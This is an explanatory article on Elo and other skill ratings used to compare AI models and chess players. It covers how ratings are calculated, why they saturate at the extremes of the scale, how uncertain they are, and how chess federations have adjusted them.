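# Elo and other skill ratings as measures of AI capability, and why they flatten at the top and bottom of the scale

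## What a skill rating is and what it means for one to saturate

A skill rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from their wins, draws and losses. The best-known kind is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for American chess players around 1960. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how a game between them will go. Researchers now also give such ratings to AI systems, including chess programs, language models that play games against each other, and chatbots whose answers people compare side by side.

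These ratings can saturate, or flatten, at the top and bottom of the scale, so that a real difference in capability between two systems no longer appears as a difference in rating. Saturation has more than one cause.

### Why a win rate is not enough

A player who wins 80% of their games may be a master or a beginner who has only played weaker beginners. Elo (1978) observed in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that even a tournament score reflects only how a player did against the opponents in that tournament. The same problem arises with AI. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, contrasts games with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward and the reward measures how well it is doing. The result of a two-player game depends on the opponent as well, so a rating has to account for both players.

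Chess federations rated players before Elo. In the 1950s the United States Chess Federation used the Harkness system, whose main formula took the average rating of a player's opponents and added 50 points for every win in excess of losses. Suppose a player rated 2400 wins all five games against opponents who average 1800. The formula gives 1800 + 250 = 2050 for the event, which lowers the player's rating after a perfect result. A player rated 1200 who loses all five games against the same opponents gets 1800 − 250 = 1550, which raises their rating. Elo considered such cases "not at all unlikely".

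In 1959 the United States Chess Federation put Elo in charge of a committee to review its ratings. He set out to build a system based on measurement theory rather than a convenient formula. The US federation has used his system since 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970.

### Why AI evaluators adopted it

Most AI benchmarks are tests with a fixed set of questions and a maximum score. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the Kaggle Game Arena in 2025, gives as a reason for turning to games that a benchmark becomes less useful for telling models apart as they approach 100% on it. The Game Arena is a public platform where AI models play each other, and the games get harder as the opponents get stronger. By February 2026 the platform had a chess leaderboard in Elo ratings, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top. *Advancing AI benchmarking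 with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and the social deduction game Werewolf.

*ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to engineering. Language models design robots, both the body and the control program, and the robots try to push each other off a raised ring in a physics simulator. Every strong robot becomes an opponent for later ones, so the standard keeps rising, and the paper describes the arena as "non-saturating".

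Some researchers want Elo mainly for its units. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use extra computation, argues that raw scores on open-ended tasks change in meaning as computation grows, and that converting them to Elo makes their meaning stable again. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) even rates agents that have no opponent, by turning single-player environments into simulated two-player games and calculating ratings from the win rates.

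### How to read a rating gap

If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected score is the average result the formula predicts for A, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. It differs from the chance of winning because draws add to it. An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The difference matters in chess because draws are common. Berg found in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that equally rated strong players draw between 35% and 55% of their games.

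| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

The odds are the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's. Each additional 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the odds by ten, so an Elo difference is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds.

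Because adding points multiplies odds, ratings can predict games between players who have never met. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, then A's odds against C are 10 × 10, or 100 to 1. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates its chess-playing language model, QUEEN, at 2697 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. From the 626-point gap, it derives an expected win rate of 97.4% for QUEEN (strictly, an expected score). Each model played 32 games against the same eight chess engines, and the win rate was calculated from the resulting ratings, not from games between the two models.

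The prediction relies on the game being transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones calls this requirement the central limitation of the Elo system, since in a game like rock-paper-scissors the ratings don't help predict who wins.

A toy model that Jones credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano helps show what rating points mean. Each player draws a certain number of random numbers, and whoever holds the highest one wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two games in three, because every number is equally likely to be the highest and that player holds two-thirds of them. A player with ten times as many draws wins ten games in eleven, which is exactly a 400-point gap. In this model, every further 400 points requires ten times as many draws. *When Agents Slow Down* compares real agents with one that spends its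 computation on independent attempts, which gains 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in computation.

Real play can come fairly close to the toy model. Jones trained programs to play Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides. Over the range where the programs were improving, their ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation.

### Where the number 400 comes from, and how well the formula fits

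*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the base of 10 and the divisor of 400 as historical conventions from chess, but there is some reasoning behind them. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve, and set 200 points equal to one standard deviation. A player 200 points stronger than the opponent then has odds of about 3.17 to 1. The formula above uses a slightly different curve, the logistic, which is easier to calculate. It gives almost the same odds if every 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which means multiplying them by ten for every 400 points.

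The bell curve and the logistic curve are nearly identical for small rating gaps but differ for large ones. At a gap of 600 points, the bell curve gives odds of about 58 to 1 in favor of the stronger player, and the logistic gives about 31 to 1. Elo thought the logistic might describe large gaps better, but he had too few reliable games between badly mismatched players to be sure.

Berg later tested the logistic formula on about 2.1 million games from a database of players rated 2000 or higher. The predictions were fairly accurate. The largest error came from the advantage of moving first, which the formula leaves out and which was worth about 35 points. A smaller error grew with the rating gap. Weaker players scored somewhat better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between computer engines rated above 2900, however, the stronger engine did better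 than predicted. Elo predictions are therefore less accurate when the rating gap is large, and the direction of the error can depend on who is playing.

### Why the zero is arbitrary

The formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so whoever sets up a rating scale has to choose a reference point. The United States Chess Federation chose 1500 as the rating of an average club player, according to ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating*. Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong amateur because players were used to it, and left enough room below to keep ratings from going negative.

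AI researchers have chosen different zero points for their ratings. Jones set zero at perfect play, so a Hex program that plays imperfectly has a negative rating. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* set zero at an agent that acts at random, so an agent that has learned anything useful should have a positive rating.

Ratings from different scales therefore can't be compared. The best robot designed by GPT-6 Astra has a rating of 1539 in *ArtifactArena*, but this does not mean that GPT-6 Astra builds robots less well than QUEEN plays chess. The meaningful number is the gap to the next model in the same arena. Claude Fable 5.1 has a rating of 1310, which is 229 points lower, so GPT-6 Astra's robot has an expected score of about 0.79 against Claude's.

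Elo ratings form an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius, on which equal differences have equal meaning but ratios have none. A player rated 2000 is therefore not twice as strong as one rated 1000. Elo used this example to show what a scale proportional to the odds would look like. The 1,000-point gap between a novice at 1000 and an expert at 2000 amounts to odds of about 316 to 1. If the novice were set at 1, the expert would be at about 316 and a world champion rated 2700 at about 17,780.

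### Three kinds of saturation

The formula accepts a rating gap of any size, so the scale has no top or bottom. But there are three ways a rating can stop registering differences in skill.

**Game saturation.** Sometimes the game has no room for better or worse play. Two players who never make a mistake at tic-tac-toe will draw every game, even if one is far more capable than the other. More games or stronger opponents won't separate them, because neither can improve on perfect play, so the evaluator needs a harder game. The claim that a contest will never saturate is therefore true only while players can still get better results by improving.

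**Result saturation.** In other cases there is plenty of room in the game, but the results cannot locate the player. If one player beats another 100–0, the winner is clearly stronger, but the score is compatible with a gap of 1,000 points or of 3,000. Running the formula backwards shows the problem. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which rates chess engines written by AI agents, uses this version:

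gap = −400 × log10(1/s − 1)

If a player scores 75% of the available points against an opponent, the estimated gap between them is about 191 Elo points, whereas a score of 100% gives an infinite gap. For the same reason, the standard way of rating a player's performance in a single event cannot produce a rating for a perfect or a zero score. *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* (2023) notes that this is awkward for tennis Grand Slams, where the champion has won every match.

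Published tables may still show a number in such cases. Bhaskar and colleagues tested C1-4B, an earlier chess-playing language model, which lost all 32 of its games and is listed with a rating of 514 and an asterisk. Two cut-down versions of their own model are also listed at 514. Yet on the same 1,000 chess puzzles, C1-4B avoided a mistake on its first move 43.2% of the time, against 9.7% and 1.3% for the cut-down versions. The ratings show none of these large differences in skill. The shared 514 probably reflects how it was calculated more than how the models played. Weaker opponents, against whom each model could win some games, would help to separate them.

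The third problem, which Engels and colleagues call **task saturation**, is that a system's rating at a particular task can stop changing as its general capability rating rises, even when the task rating is accurate. They found this when they had language models write programs to play Counting-to-21, a game where players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count and the first to reach 21 wins. More capable models wrote better programs until they discovered the winning strategy, after which extra capability brought no gain. Plotted against general capability, the task rating is flat, then rises, then is flat again.

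In Counting-to-21 the upper flat stretch is also a case of game saturation, since nobody can improve on a winning strategy. The lower one is what Engels and colleagues call task incompetence. Their example is a toddler at chess, who wins no games. Chess has plenty of room for improvement, but a toddler who becomes somewhat cleverer will still win none until they can follow the rules. Losing every game also produces result saturation. So when several weak systems share the same low rating, they may be equally bad at the task, or they may differ a good deal but have met opponents too strong to show it. The rating alone is not enough to tell which is true, and for C1-4B the difference showed only on the chess puzzles.

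## How ratings are calculated from game results

There are two common ways to calculate ratings from game results. One, long used by chess federations, adjusts both players' ratings after every game. The other finds the ratings that best fit the full set of results. AI evaluators have used both, but the second suits AI models better.

### Updating ratings after each game

In the running method, a player's new rating R' after a game is

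R' = R + K(S − E)

Here R is the old rating, E is the expected score, and S is the actual score, counted in the same way. K is a constant that limits how far a single game can move a rating.

Suppose player A has a rating of 1400, player B has a rating of 1600, and K is 32. The 200-point gap gives A an expected score of 0.24. If A wins, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and rises to 1424. B loses the same number and falls to 1576. If B wins, as expected, B takes only about 8 points from A. If they draw, A takes about 8 points from B, because A did better than expected.

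A high K lets a rating catch up quickly when a player improves, but it also makes the rating swing with luck. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values of K as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, and tests the effect of K on simulated language models. Model A beat model B 75% of the time, and B beat model C 75% of the time, so both rating gaps should have been about 191 points. All three models started at 1400. With K at 1, the gaps were 118 and 149, because the ratings had not moved far enough from the starting point. With K at 16, a single run gave gaps of 270 and 213. Averaging the ratings over 100 shuffled orders of the games brought the K = 16 gaps close to the correct value, at 178 and 198.

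Shuffling helps because the running method depends on the order of the games. Suppose players A and B both start at 1500 and play 20 games with K set to 32. A wins the first ten and B wins the last ten. The match is tied, but B finishes about 130 points ahead. A's rating was high by the time B started winning, so B's first wins earned more points than A's had. If B had won the first ten games instead, A would have finished ahead by the same amount.

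For human players this is partly an advantage. Someone who loses ten games and then wins ten may have improved, and the recent games better reflect how they play now. A finished language model does not improve between games, so the 130 points are an error. The problem is worst for closely matched models. In simulations of 1,000 games, Boubdir and colleagues found that the ratings were stable when one model won 60% of the time, but repeatedly crossed when the true win rate was close to 50%. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings of the games.

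### Fitting all the results at once

The second method uses the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo ratings. Each player has one strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A's odds are 3 to 1, so A wins 75% of the time. An Elo rating R expresses the same strength on a logarithmic scale, with strength equal to 10^(R/400).

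The calculation starts from a table called a win-rate matrix, in which each row shows how often one player beat each of the others. In this one, A and C have not yet met:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | no games |
| B | 0.25 | – | 0.75 |
| C | no games | 0.25 | – |

The evaluator then looks for the ratings under which these results are most probable, an approach known as maximum likelihood. In practice this usually means minimizing an equivalent quantity, the cross-entropy loss:

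Loss = −Σ n_ij [w_ij ln E_ij + (1 − w_ij) ln(1 − E_ij)]

The sum covers every pair of players who played each other. For players i and j, n_ij is the number of games between them, w_ij is the share of those games that i won, and E_ij is i's expected score under the ratings being tried. The loss is large when results that occurred often have a low probability under those ratings.

For A and B alone, the loss per game is 0.590 at a gap of 100 points and 0.595 at a gap of 300. It is lowest, 0.562, at a gap of 191 points, where A's expected score equals the observed 75%. With many players, one set of ratings has to fit all the pairs at once, so a computer starts from a guess and adjusts the ratings until the loss stops falling. Engels and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a standard optimization routine, for this step. They gave each model a separate rating for each role because the two sides in their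 games had different roles.

The loss depends only on the gaps between ratings, so the evaluator still has to set a reference point, usually by choosing one player as an anchor and holding its rating at a set value. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, held Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that once one rating is fixed and there are enough games, at most one set of ratings can fit the results best.

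### Why the full fit suits AI models

Both methods use the difference between a player's actual and expected scores. When the loss is at its lowest, each player's total expected score equals their total actual score. The running method uses the difference from one game at a time. Liu and colleagues show that each Elo update is a small step toward a lower loss for that game alone, and that the ratings rarely settle over a series of such steps.

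Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that there is exactly one set of ratings from which the next game produces no change on average, and that this is the maximum-likelihood set. Running ratings tend to move toward this set and then fluctuate around it. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, on the Chatbot Arena team's blog, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) also write that the full fit converges to the true value, if one exists, but the running score doesn't.

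The full fit weights all games equally, regardless of their order. This would be a mistake for an improving chess player, because it would blend early and late games together. It is reasonable for an AI model that stays the same, but companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Engels and colleagues ran most of their games over two months in early 2025 and treated every model as fixed, though they acknowledged that some providers might have updated their models during that time.

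*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the website, used the Bradley-Terry model for its rankings. Fitting this model to all the votes at once differs less from updating ratings after each vote if an evaluator averages the running ratings over many vote orders. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,321 votes about 20 chatbots, averaging the running ratings over 1,000 shuffles, and both predicted votes about equally well. The rankings still differed for some closely matched models. The running method put Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, and the full fit reversed them. Koala had won many games against weak models, and Liu and colleagues argue that the running method gave those wins too much weight.

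### What the model predicts for players who have not met

The win-rate matrix above has no games between A and C, but the Bradley-Terry model still predicts how often A would win. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, so A's odds against C should be 9 to 1, which is a 90% win rate. If B is the anchor at 1500, A's rating is 1691 and C's is 1309.

Now suppose A and C play 100 games, and A wins only 75. If A's true chance were 90%, luck would rarely push the total below 84. Assuming that the other two win rates are accurate, the model doesn't fit. The evaluator can refit the ratings with all three pairs counting equally, but this spreads the error around without removing it:

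| Pair | Observed win rate | Predicted after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 68% |
| B against C | 75% | 68% |
| A against C | 75% | 82% |

More games would not correct the predictions, because one number per player can't describe these results. One possible reason is that weaker players do better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts, as Berg found in human chess. Another is that C may have a style that is awkward for A in particular. In an extreme case, C could even beat A, which would make the results circular.

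A poor fit can put players in the wrong order even when the results are not circular. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes games in which player 1 has a slight edge over both other players, while player 2 almost always beats player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. If every pair plays once per round, player 2 averages 1.40 points per round and player 1 averages 1.10. The fit has to match these totals, so player 2 gets the higher rating, and the model wrongly predicts that player 2 will beat player 1.

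Readers can't see problems like this on a leaderboard that publishes only ratings. To find them, an evaluator has to compare the predicted and observed win rates for each pair. This comparison is even more important because the ratings from a poorly fitting model also depend on which pairs play most often, as Hamilton and colleagues prove.

### Rating a new system against fixed opponents

An evaluator who wants to rate one new system doesn't have to recalculate everyone else's rating. The system can play opponents whose ratings are already known, and the evaluator holds those ratings fixed. Only the new rating is then unknown, and the maximum-likelihood value is the one that solves

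Σ(S_i − E_i) = 0

S_i is the new system's score in game i, and E_i is its expected score in that game. The solution is the rating at which the system's total expected score equals its total actual score.

Suppose a new chess program plays ten games against each of three engines, rated 1000, 1200 and 1400, and scores 16 points out of 30. A rating of 1200 would predict 15 points and a rating of about 1228 would predict 16, so the program's estimated rating is about 1228. The estimate depends only on the total score, so the program would get the same rating for 8, 5 and 3 points against the three engines as for 10, 6 and 0. The second pattern might be a sign that the rating fits the results poorly.

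*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to rate language models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. The engine's lowest level has a rating of about 250, and each further level adds 125 points. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, had the highest rating of the models rated this way, at about 758. The ratings reflect more than chess skill, because a model also lost if it repeatedly failed to give the chess program a valid instruction.

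Such a rating inherits any error in the opponents' ratings. If the listed rating of every Dragon level were 100 points too high, o3's rating would be 100 points too high as well. Kolasani and colleagues took the levels' ratings from an estimate based on Chess.com games, and calculated their confidence intervals as if that estimate were exact. The equation also has no finite solution for a system that wins every game or loses every game.

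### How uncertain a rating is

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of games, so evaluators often publish a range around it. A common way to calculate the range is the bootstrap. The evaluator makes a new list of games by drawing one at random from the record, putting it back, and drawing again until the list is as long as the record. Each game goes back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others do not appear at all. The evaluator then fits the ratings to this list and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of a model's resulting ratings form its 95% interval.

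Engels and colleagues resampled the games 200 times. If A has beaten B in 75 of 100 games, most of the resampled lists will contain between 66 and 83 wins for A. The interval for the rating gap would therefore run from about 115 to 275 points, which is wide for 100 games. Some formulas give an interval without resampling. LMArena's *arena rank*, the code behind the current Chatbot Arena leaderboards, uses one and also reweights the data for models with fewer comparisons.

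Bootstrap intervals reflect the uncertainty that comes from chance in which games were recorded, but not errors from a rating model that fits the results poorly or from an unrepresentative set of games.

Other rating systems also track how uncertain each player's rating is, and update that estimate as results come in. The best known are Glicko, which Mark Glickman developed for chess, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how each works.

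Glicko-2, the later version of Glicko, keeps three numbers for each player: a rating, a "rating deviation" for how uncertain the rating is, and a volatility for how erratic the player's results are. A player with an uncertain rating moves further after each game. Results against an opponent with an uncertain rating count for less, because the system multiplies the difference between actual and expected score by

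g = 1/√(1 + 3φ²/π²)

where φ is the opponent's rating deviation in units of about 174 Elo points. For a newcomer with a deviation of 350 points, g is about 0.67, so a surprising result against them counts about two-thirds as much as one against a player whose rating is certain.

TrueSkill represents each player's skill as a bell curve, with an average r and a spread σ. The chance that A beats B is

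Φ((r_A − r_B − ε)/√(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability using the bell curve. β measures how much a player's performance varies from game to game, and ε is the margin a player needs to win rather than draw. When σ_A or σ_B is large, a given difference in average skill is weaker evidence about who will win. After each game, TrueSkill updates each player's average and spread.

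It isn't clear that tracking uncertainty makes predictions about chatbots much better. Tang and colleagues tested Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a running version of Bradley-Terry on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena. Elo was the least accurate by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and the other three were about equal. But the running Bradley-Terry, like Elo, doesn't track uncertainty. Its update differs from Elo's only in step size and a double weight on draws, so those settings must explain its better results.

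### How draws count

The simplest approach, used so far, counts a draw as half a win for each player. In the full fit, evaluators can do this by counting each draw as one win and one loss, and each decisive game as two games with the same result. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena used this version.

Counting a draw as half a win lets the model predict a player's expected score, but not how often the players will draw. A model with a separate draw parameter can predict both. One version requires the winner to be better on the day by some margin m:

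chance that A wins = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B + m − R_A)/400))

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the chance that B wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. If m is 120 points, two equally rated players each win a third of their games and draw the other third. When one player is rated 400 points higher, about 12% of their games are draws. The ε in TrueSkill works similarly to m.

Both approaches treat a draw as evidence that the players are close in strength. Tang and colleagues doubt that this is true of chatbots, since two models of very different ability may both answer an easy question well. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in their data were draws. They had each rating system predict every vote before using it to update the ratings, then repeated the test without updating after draws. Average accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the system, even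 though the systems still had to predict the draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come from using less data.

Leaving out draws improved accuracy only slightly in absolute terms. Elo's accuracy on votes about search-based chatbots, for example, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. All four systems update ratings after each game, so the experiment doesn't show whether leaving out draws would improve ratings fitted to all the games at once.

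The same study looked at which votes ended in draws. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty, and the easiest were 37% more likely to produce a draw. A small rating gap between the two models hardly raised the chance of a draw, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem if most of the gaps were small. In the model above, with a margin of 120 points, a 100-point gap lowers the share of draws only from 33% to 31%.

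### How stable language model ratings are

Even with a full fit, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes from the GPT-4 era for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader. Removing just two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Those votes were its losses to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect because the actual score is so far from the expected score.

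The two votes were found by searching for the worst case, and removing two at random would be very unlikely to have the same effect. Two were enough only because the top two models had almost equal ratings. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more fragile where the gaps were smaller. The problem also occurs outside AI. In a record of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 was enough to change the top team. The most stable ranking came from MT-bench, where expert judges compared answers to 80 carefully chosen questions, and changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

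Publishing intervals does not fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on bootstrap intervals, in which models can share a place if their intervals overlap. In some cases, the sole leader lost that status after they removed a small fraction of the votes.

Some of the instability comes from the people who vote. The *am-ELO* method estimates a reliability θ_k for each voter k along with the ratings:

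chance that voter k prefers model i to model j = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_k(R_i − R_j)))

A voter with a high θ_k usually prefers the higher-rated model, while a voter with a negative θ_k tends to prefer the lower-rated one. Liu and colleagues tested the method by corrupting the votes of up to half the voters, for example by reversing every win and loss. In three of their four tests, the rankings were only about 30% as inconsistent as those from methods that weight all voters equally. The fourth test turned every corrupted vote into a tie, which had little effect on any method. Nearly all the corrupted voters received negative values, so an evaluator could identify and exclude them. But the method measures reliability by agreement with the overall ranking, so a careful voter with unusual preferences would also get a low value.

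## Why one-sided results leave a rating uncertain

A player who wins every game has no finite maximum-likelihood rating, because a higher rating always makes the result more probable. Suppose a chess program wins all ten of its games against an opponent rated 1500. If it were 400 points stronger than the opponent, it would have a 39% chance of doing this. The chance would be 91% at 800 points and 99% at 1,200 points. For a player who loses every game, a lower rating always fits better.

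Rating software may still print a number in such cases, because it stops after a set number of steps. Butler and Whelan note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2000) that when a fitting routine runs out of steps, the usual reason is that some ratings have no finite value. The printed number then depends mostly on when the routine stopped.

### When finite ratings exist

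Infinite ratings can occur even if nobody has a perfect record. Butler and Whelan give an example with four teams. Teams a and b play twice and win one game each, and so do c and d. The only other game is a win for a over c. Every team has at least one win and one loss, but the ratings of a and b can rise together without limit, because this leaves the results within each pair just as probable and makes a's win over c more probable.

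Ford gave the general condition in 1957, in *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons*. All the ratings are finite if and only if the players cannot be split into two groups where one never takes a point from the other. In the example, c and d never took a point from a and b. If d beats b, all four ratings become finite, with a and d about 120 points above b and c. That one game reduces the estimated gap between the average rating of a and b and that of c and d from infinity to zero.

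Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the condition is necessary. If a group of players has won all its games against everyone else, doubling the strength of each player in it, which adds about 120 Elo points, makes every one of those wins more probable. Games inside the group stay as probable as before, because the ratios between its members' strengths haven't changed. Doubling the strengths again improves the fit again, so there is no best fit. If the group has never played anyone outside it, the rating gap between it and the other players could be anything.

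Whether a set of games meets Ford's condition depends on the number of games and how unequal the players are. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes Simons and Yao's result that, when everyone plays everyone, finite ratings are very likely if there are enough games and the range of strengths is small. A wide range makes perfect scores common. For example, a player who wins 99% of the time against an opponent has a 37% chance of winning 100 games in a row.

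### How precision falls as results become one-sided

A rating can also be finite but very imprecise. The standard error usually measures this imprecision. It is roughly how far the estimate tends to be from the true value by chance. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

The standard error comes from how sharply the probability of the results falls as the rating moves away from the best fit. Let p be the stronger player's expected score and S the actual score in one game. The logarithm of the result's probability is S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p). When the rating gap grows by one point, this changes at a rate of (S − p)/173.7, where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. That rate itself falls by p(1 − p)/173.7² per point. Adding this up over n games gives a quantity called the Fisher information:

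I = n·p(1 − p)/173.7²

The standard error is one divided by the square root of the information:

SE = 173.7/√(n·p(1 − p))

Kolasani and colleagues used the same calculation, summed over opponents of different strengths, for the confidence intervals on their language models' chess ratings. For a match of 100 games against one opponent whose rating is known, it gives these values:

| True gap | Expected score | Standard error after 100 games | Games needed for a standard error of 35 |
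|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 35 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 41 | 140 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 60 | 300 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 101 | 840 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 175 | 2,550 |

A match in which one player scores 99% needs about 25 times as many games as an even match to measure the rating gap with the same precision. The rating curve is so flat at that end that each percentage point of score corresponds to about 175 Elo points, compared with 7 in an even match. This more than offsets the smaller effect of luck on the score, which is about 1 percentage point in 100 games, compared with 5 for equal players.

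The formula assumes that every game ends in a win or a loss. Draws make scores less variable, so the true error is smaller when draws are common. If two equal players draw half their games, the error after 100 games is about 25 points instead of the 35 the formula gives.

Near a perfect score, a single standard error describes the uncertainty poorly, because the range of plausible rating gaps extends much further upward than downward. A 98–2 result gives an estimated gap of 676 points, 99–1 gives 798, and 100–0 gives infinity.

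### What a 100–0 match does show

A perfect score sets a lower limit on the rating gap but no upper limit. To have at least a 5% chance of winning 100 games out of 100, a player needs an expected score of at least 0.9705 per game, since 0.9705 to the 100th power is about 0.05. That corresponds to a gap of 607 points. A 100–0 result therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the winner is at least about 600 points ahead.

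Ten straight wins support a rating gap of at least 180 points, and 1,000 straight wins support a gap of at least about 1,010. In long matches, raising this minimum by another 400 points takes about ten times as many straight wins.

Kolasani and colleagues had language models play 30 games each against a program that picks legal moves at random. OpenAI's o3, on its medium reasoning setting, won all 30, which puts it at least 390 points above the random player. More than ten other models scored zero, often because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move, so these games can't be used to rank them against each other.

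### How the assumed curve affects large gaps

The size of a large gap also depends on whether the evaluator uses the logistic curve or Elo's original bell curve. The rating regulations of the World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), include a table that stays close to the bell curve:

| Score | Gap on the logistic curve | Gap in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 70 | 72 |
| 0.76 | 200 | 202 |
| 0.90 | 382 | 366 |
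| 0.95 | 512 | 470 |
| 0.98 | 676 | 589 |
| 0.99 | 798 | 677 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 800 |

A player who scores 99% is 121 points further ahead on one curve than on the other for the same games. FIDE's regulations describe the gap for a perfect score as "necessarily indeterminate" and list it as 800 by convention. Changing the curve does not remove the infinite ratings. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that the bell-curve model has no finite estimates in the same situations.

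The lower limit on the rating gap from a 100–0 match also depends on the curve, and falls from 607 points to about 535 if the bell curve is correct. Scores predicted from a rating gap depend on the curve too. The chess model QUEEN's expected score of 97.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol would be 98.7% on the bell curve, which would halve GPT-5.6 Sol's expected score.

Telling which curve is better takes a lot of data. At a gap of 600 points, an evaluator would need roughly 600 games between players whose ratings are already accurate, but badly mismatched players seldom play each other.

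### How often chess favorites actually score

Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician who has advised FIDE on its ratings, analyzed 1.54 million FIDE games from 2007 to 2010 in *The Elo rating system* (2011). He found that favorites scored less than FIDE's table predicted over most of the range. His *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), which covers the five years up to 2023, reports that the shortfall had grown. ChessBase's *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* reports 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 in which players rated in the 1900s met players rated in the 1400s.

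| Games | Rating gap | Score in FIDE's table | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | 240 | 80% | 76% |
| 2007–2010 | 400 | 92% | 88% |
| 2017–2019 | about 500 | 96% | 87% |
| Five years to 2023 | 200 | 76% | 68% |

The ratings behind these figures were too spread out, but the curve had about the right shape. Favorites also fell short at gaps of around 200 points, where the logistic and bell curves agree. In the 2011 analysis, the predictions fitted well once Sonas multiplied every rating gap by five-sixths.

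By 2023, ratings overstated the differences between players much more than before. Against opponents rated about 1400, players rated 1000 performed like players rated 1144, and players rated 2000 performed like players rated 1731, so a 1,000-point gap in ratings corresponded to a gap of less than 600 points in results. Sonas mainly blames the formula for newcomers' first ratings, which started many of them too low. These underrated newcomers then took points from established players, whose ratings fell.

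Very strong favorites were an exception for a time. In 2010–2011, players rated 2400 to 2799 scored more than 95% against opponents rated at least 412 points lower. The figure fell to 94.2% in 2016–2017 and 92.1% in 2022–2023. Berg's chess engines beat weaker engines more often than predicted, which also suggests that no single correction for large gaps will suit every group of players.

### FIDE's rules for large gaps

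FIDE has long limited the effect of mismatches on ratings. Under its 400-point rule, any larger rating gap counts as 400 points, so the favorite's expected score never exceeds 92%. A grandmaster with a K of 10 gains at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent.

This rule benefits players who score above 92% in such games. In the 2007–2010 data, players rated 700 to 900 points above their opponents typically scored between 98% and 100%, and Sonas saw no good reason to keep the rule. In 2022 FIDE limited players to one use of it per tournament. By 2024 Sonas was recommending that FIDE restore the full rule, because most heavy favorites were no longer reaching 92%. FIDE did so that March.

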